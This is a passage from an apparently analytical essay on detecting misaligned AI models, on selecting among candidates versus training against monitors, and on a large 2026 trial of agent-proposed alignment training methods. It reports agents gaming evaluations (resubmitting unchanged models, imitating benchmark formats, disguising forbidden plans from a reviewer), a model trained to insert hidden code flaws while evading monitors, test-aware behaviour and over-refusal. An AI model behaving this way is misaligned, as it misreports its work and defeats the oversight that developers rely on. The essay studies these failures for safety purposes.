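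Other settings gave different results. Models trained with direct preference optimisation, which here learned from a fixed set of answers instead of the model's own, lied less than 25% of the time with realistic detectors. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model also kept the reinforcement-learning models mostly honest. The conjecture therefore holds only for some combinations of detector and training method. These were small models that had already been trained to be honest, and Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether the favourable results would hold for much larger ones. They recommend keeping additional monitors out of training to check whether a model has adapted to the one used for labelling. Zhou and Tao found in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) that training against a monitor can hide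 misbehaviour from it.

No published experiment appears to use the same detector for both training and selection on the same training recipes. Such an experiment would train one group of models with the detector in the loss and another without it, select from the second group with the detector, and compare the results using a measure that neither group was trained on.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made a similar comparison, but selected among single answers instead of whole models. They treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth and trained other reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers against an imitation, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. With both methods, the true score at first rose along with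 the imitation's score and later fell.

Selection and reinforcement learning reached fairly similar true scores when they had raised the imitation reward model's score by the same amount. Reinforcement learning's true score was lower at first but peaked higher. This is some evidence that selection isn't inherently safer than training. But a detector that a model can evade with one small change may behave differently from a reward model that is slightly wrong about many answers.

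The comparison also shows how much depends on the amount of selection. Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved from the original model's answers by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" measures how far choosing the best of n samples shifts the output distribution, using the KL divergence from the original distribution. The divergence is 1.6 for n = 12 and 10 for n = 60,000, the largest n tested, so choosing among 12 candidates is a small amount of selection by this measure. The paper found that the true score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The true score therefore rises until d reaches α/(2β) and then falls.

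### When selection gains little

The 50% in MacDermott's example depends heavily on both the test and the training ideas. This is the chance that a model that passes is aligned, for different starting chances and likelihood ratios:

| Aligned before testing | Likelihood ratio 2 | Likelihood ratio 9 | Likelihood ratio 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 8% | 45% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 67% | 90% | 99% |

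If one idea in 100 works and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass the test, selection raises the chance of alignment from 1% to about 2%. A developer in that position needs better training ideas or a better test, and more retraining won't help.

Combining several detectors can give a better test. If two detectors each have a likelihood ratio of 9 and make independent errors, requiring a model to pass both gives a ratio of 81. This raises the chance that the model is aligned from 10% to 90%, although the developer now needs 11 trainings on average. The gain is smaller if the detectors miss the same models. For example, if each detector misses 10 out of 100 misaligned models and their errors are independent, both miss only about one. If both miss six, the combined ratio falls to 0.81/0.06 = 13.5, and the chance of alignment is 60%.

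Training ideas can also succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea on the list works, and a 90% chance that none does. A developer who keeps retraining will eventually get a pass in either case, so the pass alone leaves the chance of alignment at 10%. Knowing how many models failed first changes that estimate much more. The chance is 50% if the first model passes, 10% if one fails before the pass, and about 1% if two do.

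The 12 candidates probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence. They are likely to be closely related because they come from the same pretrained model, and Chang and colleagues found that two fine-tuned copies of one model failed on nearly the same jailbreaks. If the detector flags 11 of the 12, the developer should be suspicious of the one that passes and report the 11 failures along with the pass.

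MacDermott's developer also picks each new idea at random, whereas real developers use past scores to decide what to try next. When the 12 candidates are fixed in advance, the harm from selection is limited. If each training run has probability q of producing a certain kind of model, the chance of selecting one from n models is at most nq, because at least one of the n must be of that kind. For example, if one run in 1,000 produces a model that can deceive the detector, choosing among 12 gives at most a 1.2% chance of releasing such a model. Gradient descent against the detector has no such limit, because it can reach models that ordinary training would almost never produce.

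A developer who adjusts the recipe after every result loses part of this protection, because q may grow between rounds. The process then starts to resemble training against the detector, although a few dozen pass-or-fail results provide far less information than thousands of gradient steps. Selection bias is a separate problem that occurs even if no model can deceive the detector.

### Which signals to train on

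*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the internals of language models, as pointing out that all model training applies pressure to some proxy, such as human ratings, for the behaviour developers want. Developers therefore can't avoid training on imperfect signals, and have to decide which to train on and which to keep for validation.

Training against a detector usually makes it less useful as a test, but may also produce aligned models more often. Suppose the developer has two independent detectors, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, and 10% of training runs produce an aligned model. A model that passes both detectors has a 90% chance of being aligned. Now suppose that training against the first detector raises the share of aligned models to 30% but makes that detector useless as a test. A model that passes the second detector then has odds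 of (3/7) × 9, or a 79% chance, of being aligned.

Selecting with both detectors is safer but less likely to produce a model that passes. With only three training runs, the chance is 25%, compared with 71% for training on one detector and selecting with the other. A developer who won't release a model that fails may accept the lower chance. A developer who will release a model regardless is better off training on one detector, because a higher share of the resulting models are aligned, even though that detector is lost as a test.

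The 79% chance of alignment holds only if training models to pass the first detector doesn't also make them better at passing the second. If it does, and misaligned models pass the second detector 30% of the time instead of 10%, the chance of alignment falls to 56%. So the developer should train on one signal and validate with another whose errors are as unrelated to the first's as possible. Two language models that read the same transcripts with similar instructions would be a poor pair. A better pair might be a judge that reads the model's answers and a test that checks whether the files the model claimed to have written exist.

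Nanda gives the example of probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. If a developer trains against one fixed probe, a new probe fitted after training will probably still work. But if the developer refits the probe every 100 steps and keeps training against it, the model may end up with activations that no such probe can read. Bronson Schoen, also quoted in the essay, replies that the essential safeguard is a held-out detector. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the written reasoning, and one who trains on the written reasoning can still check the internals, but training directly on the internals may leave nothing trustworthy to check.

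Detectors' errors can also be unrelated enough to make training against them safer. The essay describes an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws in code while avoiding detection. The model learned to use its reasoning to get past a monitor that read only the code, and past one that also read its reasoning. When it had to get past both at once, its reasoning no longer helped. This is encouraging, but it is a single result from a model that is now old.

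Developers could measure how related two detectors' errors are by training against one, then checking how much less often the misbehaviour occurs and how well the other detector catches what remains. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* suggests a similar procedure with several monitors, training against some and evaluating with the others, but warns that the result may not carry over to unmeasured situations. A commenter on that post doubts that developers have enough unrelated monitors to try it.

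The same post gives a rule for when training against a monitor reduces the worst risk. It divides the models that training might produce into three kinds: aligned models, schemers that the monitor catches, and schemers that it misses. A schemer here is a model that deceives its developers in pursuit of its own aims. Suppose the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. If training removes every detectable schemer and has no other effect, 86% of the remaining models are aligned and 14% are undetectable schemers. Both shares have risen. To keep undetectable schemers at 10%, training has to multiply the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers by at least

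1 + (share of detectable schemers) / (share of aligned models),

which here is 1.5. If the monitor caught 50% and only 40% were aligned, it would be 2.25. The more models the monitor catches, the more training has to achieve beyond removing them.

Another commenter notes that discarding detectable schemers and starting again gives the same 86% and 14%, as long as the training runs are independent. Selection can therefore also increase the chance of an undetectable schemer, compared with keeping the first model and watching it closely. But the increase is known, whereas training against the monitor could make the ratio better or worse.

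Instead of penalising the flagged behaviour, the developer can examine it, find and fix the flaw in the training data or environment that encouraged it, and train again. This still uses the detector to shape later models, but less directly. Training on the flagged examples may be reasonable for frequent failures that do little harm individually, such as a model claiming to have finished work it hasn't. Training until the flag disappears is much harder to justify if the detector has caught a candidate deliberately deceiving its developers.

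### Models that recognise tests

The chance that a misaligned model passes a test can depend on the model as well as the test, although we have so far treated it as fixed for a given test. Some models can tell when someone is testing them, and a model that misbehaves only at other times will pass almost any behavioural test.

Suppose 100 training runs produce 10 aligned models, 80 that misbehave openly and 10 that misbehave only when they don't recognise a test. A detector passes nine of the aligned models, eight of the openly misbehaving ones and all ten of the test-recognising ones, so selection raises the share of test-recognising models from 10% to 37%. A better detector that catches 99% of the openly misbehaving models instead of 90% raises that share to 51%. It also raises the chance that the selected model is aligned from 33% to 45%, but it can't remove the test-recognising models.

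*Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that developers repeatedly find failures, add them to their tests and training data, and retrain the model. In its account, each round removes only the failures that developers caught, so the ones they missed remain, and the model gets more examples of what a test looks like. The argument is theoretical. It is right that good behaviour under observation is consistent with both an aligned model and one that behaves well only when watched, but that doesn't establish how often training produces the second kind.

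In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated a population of models under this kind of selection. Each model had a set of "beliefs", and each belief had one value for how good it looked on an alignment test and another for how much good it really did. Models with better test scores contributed more copies to the next generation. In the simplest version, when the two values were uncorrelated, the share of beliefs that looked good but did harm rose from a quarter to about 35% after repeated selection. When the values were perfectly correlated, the share was zero. In a more complex version, deception fell significantly without a loss in test scores only when evaluators improved over time and the tests also changed. These results follow from simple assumptions about many generations, so they illustrate the danger of reusing a fixed test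 but can't be used to predict what happens in one choice among 12 candidates.

There is direct evidence that ordinary training can make models more aware of tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Schoen and Nitishinskaya that OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test in 2% of cases at first and in over 20% later in reinforcement learning aimed at its capabilities. This counts only recognition the model put into words, so the true share of cases in which it recognized a test could be higher. The paper proposes that outside assessors examine what a model does during training and after release, in addition to testing the finished model.

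*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) takes its title from the car industry's term for software that lowers emissions only during an official test. It concludes that evaluators should assume some probability that a model is trying to detect the evaluation. Training can favour concealment even when the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. *Tatemae* (2026) measured how often a model made a safe choice when unmonitored but gave in to a conflicting demand to be helpful when the prompt indicated monitoring. The rates for six models ranged from 3.5% to 23.7%. In these cases, an obvious test would have made the model look less safe than it was. The paper recommends comparing behaviour with and without signs of monitoring.

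To check whether each candidate behaves differently when a test is obvious, the developer can send it the same 200 attacks twice, once in an obvious test and once inside a realistic conversation. Suppose 4 attacks succeed in the obvious test and 16 in the realistic conversation, including 3 that succeed in both. Then 13 succeed only in the realistic conversation and 1 only in the obvious test. If the setting made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. The developer should rank this candidate by its 16 failures, and be wary of it even if another candidate fails more often in both settings.

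This comparison requires tests that models don't recognise. The simulated conversations that Williams and colleagues used come close to meeting this requirement. A developer can also treat a rise in test recognition as a reason to reject a training method, as Anthropic did in its trial of 1,601 methods. But a method that only stops a model from mentioning tests would also pass that check.

### Measuring what a detector catches

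To calculate the chance that a passing model is aligned, the developer needs to know how often misaligned models pass. The developer can estimate this rate by fine-tuning copies of the model to misbehave in known ways, such as flattering users or lying about completed work, and mixing them with ordinary copies. Testers who don't know which copies are which then run the detector on all of them.

A small number of copies gives only a rough estimate. If the detector catches 18 of 20 misaligned copies, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 68% to 99%. If 90% of aligned models pass, the likelihood ratio for a pass could be anywhere from about 3 to 73. For a developer who starts with a 10% chance of alignment, a pass could raise that chance to anywhere from 24% to 89%. The copies also have to differ from one another, because 20 models trained on the same lies provide little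 more evidence than one.

The detection rate depends on how often a copy misbehaves. In 100 test conversations, a copy that lies in 5% of conversations has a 99.4% chance of lying at least once, but one that lies in 0.1% has only about a 10% chance, so even a perfect judge would usually miss it. The developer should make copies that misbehave at several rates and find the rate below which the detector stops working. A clean result then shows only that a candidate probably doesn't misbehave more often than that.

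Deliberately misaligned copies may also be easier to catch than models that became misaligned by accident. Li and colleagues (2026), cited by Zhou and Tao, found that monitors trained on cheating that researchers had prompted could miss cheating that arose in reinforcement learning. If a detector misses 10% of the deliberate copies but 20% of naturally misaligned models, the likelihood ratio is 4.5 instead of 9, and the 50% in MacDermott's example falls to 33%. The developer can reduce this error by including old checkpoints that developed real problems during training, provided they weren't used to build the detector.

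## A large trial: 1,601 training methods proposed by AI agents

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, which reports a trial in which AI agents, instead of people, designed the configurations. The agents proposed 1,601 methods for training ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small models. The researchers chose the best-performing methods with some tests and checked them with others, as a developer with 12 candidates should. The trial is much less informative about rare failures, because every failure it studied was common.

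### How the agents worked

Chen and colleagues used five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and matched each failure to a model that had plenty of room to improve. Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours.

An agent first read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results. It then chose a method and wrote a short paper about it, which it couldn't change after seeing the score. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or trained on a stronger model's answers. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agent saw the names of the benchmarks and the score on each, but none of the test items.

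| Failure | What the model does | Methods proposed | Gap closed by the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 162 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it processes | 149 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 150 | 67% |
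| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its text | 169 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage | 125 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 177 | 39% |
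| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 216 | 26% |

Most methods used familiar techniques, with 56% relying mainly on supervised fine-tuning and 28% on preference training. For sycophancy, the researchers also reran the search with restrictions to find out which choices mattered. Agents that could build any training data but had to use plain supervised fine-tuning closed at most 4.5% of the gap, compared with 26.4% for agents with no restrictions. Letting these restricted agents also train the model to match the answer probabilities of a frozen copy of itself raised the figure to 18.7%. The researchers ran each restricted search only once, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a developer should vary the training objective as well as the data mix.

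### Three layers of tests

The agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

share closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score).

Each method's score was the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. A method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks scores zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well by fixing one kind of attack and neglecting another.

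The second layer was a hidden benchmark for each failure. The researchers took the three leading methods on the agents' benchmarks and kept the one that scored best on the hidden benchmark.

The third layer was Petri, an auditing tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario and talks to the model under test. A judge model then scores the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. No choice depended on the Petri results, so in the main trial the hidden benchmark was the validation set for choosing among the three leaders, and Petri was the final test.

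Chen and colleagues required a hidden benchmark to test the same mechanism as the agents' benchmarks, using material from a different domain or new scenarios. The mechanism has to match because the same name can refer to several faults. For example, some models lie under pressure and others lie when told to, and training that fixes the first fault may not affect the second. Using different material prevents a method from succeeding just because the model has learned the style of the agents' benchmarks.

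For jailbreaks, the agents optimised their methods against HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which disguised harmful requests with a string of added characters, a role-play persona or a rewrite. The hidden benchmark, StrongREJECT, used an attack family that those benchmarks didn't include and scored responses differently. In the Petri audits, the auditor invented a new disguise for each harmful request. The audits therefore differed even more than StrongREJECT from what the agents had optimised against, much like holding out first an attack family and then the attackers.

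### Did the winners generalise?

For all ten failures, the top method on the agents' benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. If training had made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. Selection bias can't explain it either, because the researchers picked these methods by their scores on the agents' benchmarks, before using the hidden scores to choose anything. But beating an untrained model is a low bar, and it doesn't show that the top method was better than the one in twentieth place.

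The methods the researchers then chose using the hidden benchmark also did better than the untrained model under Petri in almost every case, in conversations of one, three and five turns. They still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Some of the evidence for larger models comes from the same hidden benchmark used to choose the methods, but the Petri audits of those models are consistent with it.

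Methods with similar benchmark scores could have very different audit results. The best methods closed 82% of the benchmark gap on deception and 79% on prompt injection. In three-turn audits, the prompt-injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, most of the way to the safe end of the scale, while the deception score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who work on AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, the agents typically had about 150 scored attempts per failure, whereas the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. The 85% is an average of the agents' best methods over several runs, and the 20% is an average of six human ideas.

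### One benchmark was not enough

Chen and colleagues reran the prompt-injection search, targeting a single benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% on one of the other two original benchmarks and −11.9% on the other, where it did worse than the untrained model.

On InjecAgent, the hidden benchmark for prompt injection, the same method closed 69.4% of the gap. A developer who tested this winning method only on InjecAgent would have concluded that it generalised well. A single hidden benchmark can miss the same weaknesses as the benchmark used for training decisions.

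The researchers then repeated the experiment on jailbreaks, with three teams of eight agents, each team optimising one benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. Almost none of this improvement carried over to other benchmarks. On three refusal benchmarks that a team hadn't optimised, its winning method changed the untrained model's average score by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

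Optimising one benchmark also rewarded over-refusal. On StrongREJECT, methods that failed the over-refusal check closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those that passed. One of the rejected models complied with only 6% of harmless requests, below the required 58%.

### The top of the ranking mattered little

A developer who ranks candidates by a validation score needs to know whether a higher score means a safer model. To test this, Chen and colleagues ranked the methods for two failures by their score on the agents' benchmarks and ran 100 three-turn Petri audits on each of four methods from each ranking. Lower scores are safer:

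| Place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came between the lowest-ranked and middle-ranked methods. For prompt injection, the top-ranked method was only 0.4 points safer than the middle-ranked one. For deception, the top-ranked method scored slightly worse than the middle-ranked one, though the uncertainty range runs from about 0.7 points safer to 1.1 points less safe. The lowest-ranked deception method was less safe than the untrained model, even though its benchmark score was positive.

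The researchers give three possible explanations. The benchmarks may be unable to produce further general improvement, models this small may be unable to get much safer in half an hour of training, or the gains may continue but require larger and larger increases in the benchmark score. Four methods per failure are too few to tell these explanations apart.

In another experiment, the researchers ran searches that accepted only methods a judge model considered novel. On sycophancy, the best method from the novel search closed 34% of the gap, compared with 23% for the best method from an ordinary search after a similar number of attempts. But under Petri, the novel method did worse than the ordinary one and was barely safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, the best methods from both searches closed 41% of the gap, but the novel one was far safer under Petri.

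The developer with 12 candidates can use the validation attacks to discard the weaker half. After that, testing the remaining candidates in different ways is probably more useful than running thousands more of the same attacks to determine which of the top two is better.

### Training larger models against Petri

In two longer runs, 12 agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model, and another 12 did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harm at once, using Petri scores as their target. Over-refusal largely determined which method won. On the smaller model, the best submission that passed every check had a combined score of 21.6%. Another scored 48.0% but refused too many harmless requests, as did every submission that scored between those two.

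The winner only just passed the over-refusal check. The researchers rejected a model if the whole 95% confidence interval for its over-refusal score was above 1.024, and the winner's interval started at 1.024. Among 340 submissions, the highest-scoring one that passes probably had some luck on that check. Selection bias therefore affects pass-or-fail checks as well as rankings, and the developer should measure the winner's over-refusal again with new harmless requests.

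Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early checkpoint of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had gone through some initial training but not most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could change only the training data. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best, which used about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

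These two figures are not a fair comparison, because the agent was again optimising for the Petri score. The 65% is the best of many such scores, and the researchers report no separate final test for this run, so the gap between the two models could be wider on a new test. Anthropic describes the new training set as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that procedure also has to prevent failures outside the ten in the audit.

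### How much of the best score was luck

In the main trial, the best score for each failure was usually the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases it upwards. To estimate the bias roughly, suppose three benchmarks have 200 items each, the untrained model scores 50% on each, and every method truly closes a quarter of the gap. The standard error of the geometric mean is then about 4 percentage points, and the highest of 150 independent scores would be about 2.65 standard errors too high, or roughly 10 points.

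An error of that size would barely affect the 82% for deception, but it would be a large part of the 26% for sycophancy. The real bias could be smaller, because the methods differed in quality and were tested on the same items. It could also be larger, because the agents saw their scores after every attempt. The hidden benchmark was used to choose among only three methods, so the expected bias there is less than one standard error.

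Some agents deliberately exploited the noise. A second monitor read the agents' work after each run, and the researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a higher score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten attempts the agent imitated a benchmark's format in the training data, and in eight it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported method.

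The monitor caught 39 cheating attempts, but the true number may be higher. The agents often wrote their intentions in their reasoning, but later models may not. The developer can remove the incentive to retest an unchanged model by averaging all its scores instead of keeping the highest.

### What the capability gate let through

The gate used 300 general knowledge questions, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 instruction-following tests. It rejected a model only if the 95% confidence interval for one of the model's scores was entirely below the untrained model's interval. At these sample sizes, a score had to drop by more than about 11 to 13 percentage points for the gate to reject the model.

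The instruction-following score fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five of them. All ten winners passed the gate. A drop in every case is unlikely to be chance, even though some cases share an untrained model.

Part of the problem is that the gate detects a drop only when the two intervals don't overlap. If both scores have the same standard error, SE, they must differ by 2 × 1.96 × SE, or 3.92 SE. The usual test for a difference requires only 1.96 × √2 × SE, or 2.77 SE. With that test, the gate would have detected drops of about 8 to 9 points and would probably have rejected the winners in those five cases.

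Detecting smaller drops requires more questions. By the formula for comparing two failure rates, detecting a fall from 70% to 65% with 80% reliability takes about 1,400 questions, seven times as many as the trial used to test instruction following. The developer should decide how large a drop is acceptable and then include enough questions in the gate to detect it.

### Why the trial can't settle the question of rare failures

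Chen and colleagues chose only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, the model therefore had to fail more than one item in ten. This range suited a study of whether agents can improve models because it left room to measure progress, but it excluded rare failures.

The same method would work badly for a developer whose candidates are already fairly safe. Suppose the starting model fails on one of 200 items. A training method that fixes that failure closes 100% of the gap, and one that adds another failure scores −100%, but either result could easily be due to chance.

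The researchers list unknown and rare failures first among the problems they leave unsolved, because agents can't optimise a score that doesn't exist. They suggest training a model to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations, and turning a few transcripts of a new failure into a full test. They also suggest estimating very small risks accurately enough for agents to optimise against them, citing Angell and colleagues.

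### An earlier trial that did not carry over to a production model

A method that works on small open models may fail on the model the developer wants to release. In an earlier trial, reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents to find ways of training a strong model using labels from a much weaker one. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as a model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days adjusting earlier methods, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

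The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, neither of which the agents had optimised for. But one of the leading methods improved Claude Sonnet 4's result by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls the method tested on Sonnet 4 the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. Anthropic apparently never tried the method that scored 0.97 at production scale. The researchers also think they may have used too simple a way of reading the model's preferences, so this single attempt is weak evidence that such methods can't transfer.

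The August trial tested its methods on larger models, but only up to about 14 billion parameters. Developers who find a promising recipe on a small model should therefore still compare candidates built from the model they will release.

The earlier trial also tested whether limiting the number of submissions prevents cheating. When agents could submit as often as they liked, some exploited this by picking lucky random seeds. Wen and colleagues found that a limit helped only when it was very strict, at about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and still found ways to cheat.

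### The case against trusting automated results

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research could lead people to release a dangerous model even if no agent is trying to deceive them. Researchers can't measure alignment directly, so they have to use substitutes such as honesty tests and judge how much those reveal about the model's behaviour after release. People make systematic mistakes in such judgements. Training agents to satisfy human reviewers may remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss.

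Bowkis and colleagues also warn against adding up results that share a hidden mistake, a problem that also arises when detectors miss the same models. They expect this problem to be worse in automated research because copies of one model share training data and tendencies.

Chen and colleagues reply that their trial avoids the first problem because it uses a benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgment, to determine whether a method works. This is a good answer for comparing methods on a known failure, but people still had to decide whether each benchmark measured the right thing. They read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before accepting it, which is enough to find obvious flaws but not rare ones.

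The objection about shared mistakes also applies to this trial, because Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code, ran the audits and judged the conversations. Some of the benchmarks score answers with fixed rules, so the evidence depends less on Claude's judgement. The objection is most serious for the Opus 4.8 run, in which Claude models trained and audited another Claude model and the audit score was also the target. A developer who uses agents to propose configurations should have people or another company's models run the final test, and should have people read some of the conversations that the judge marked as safe.
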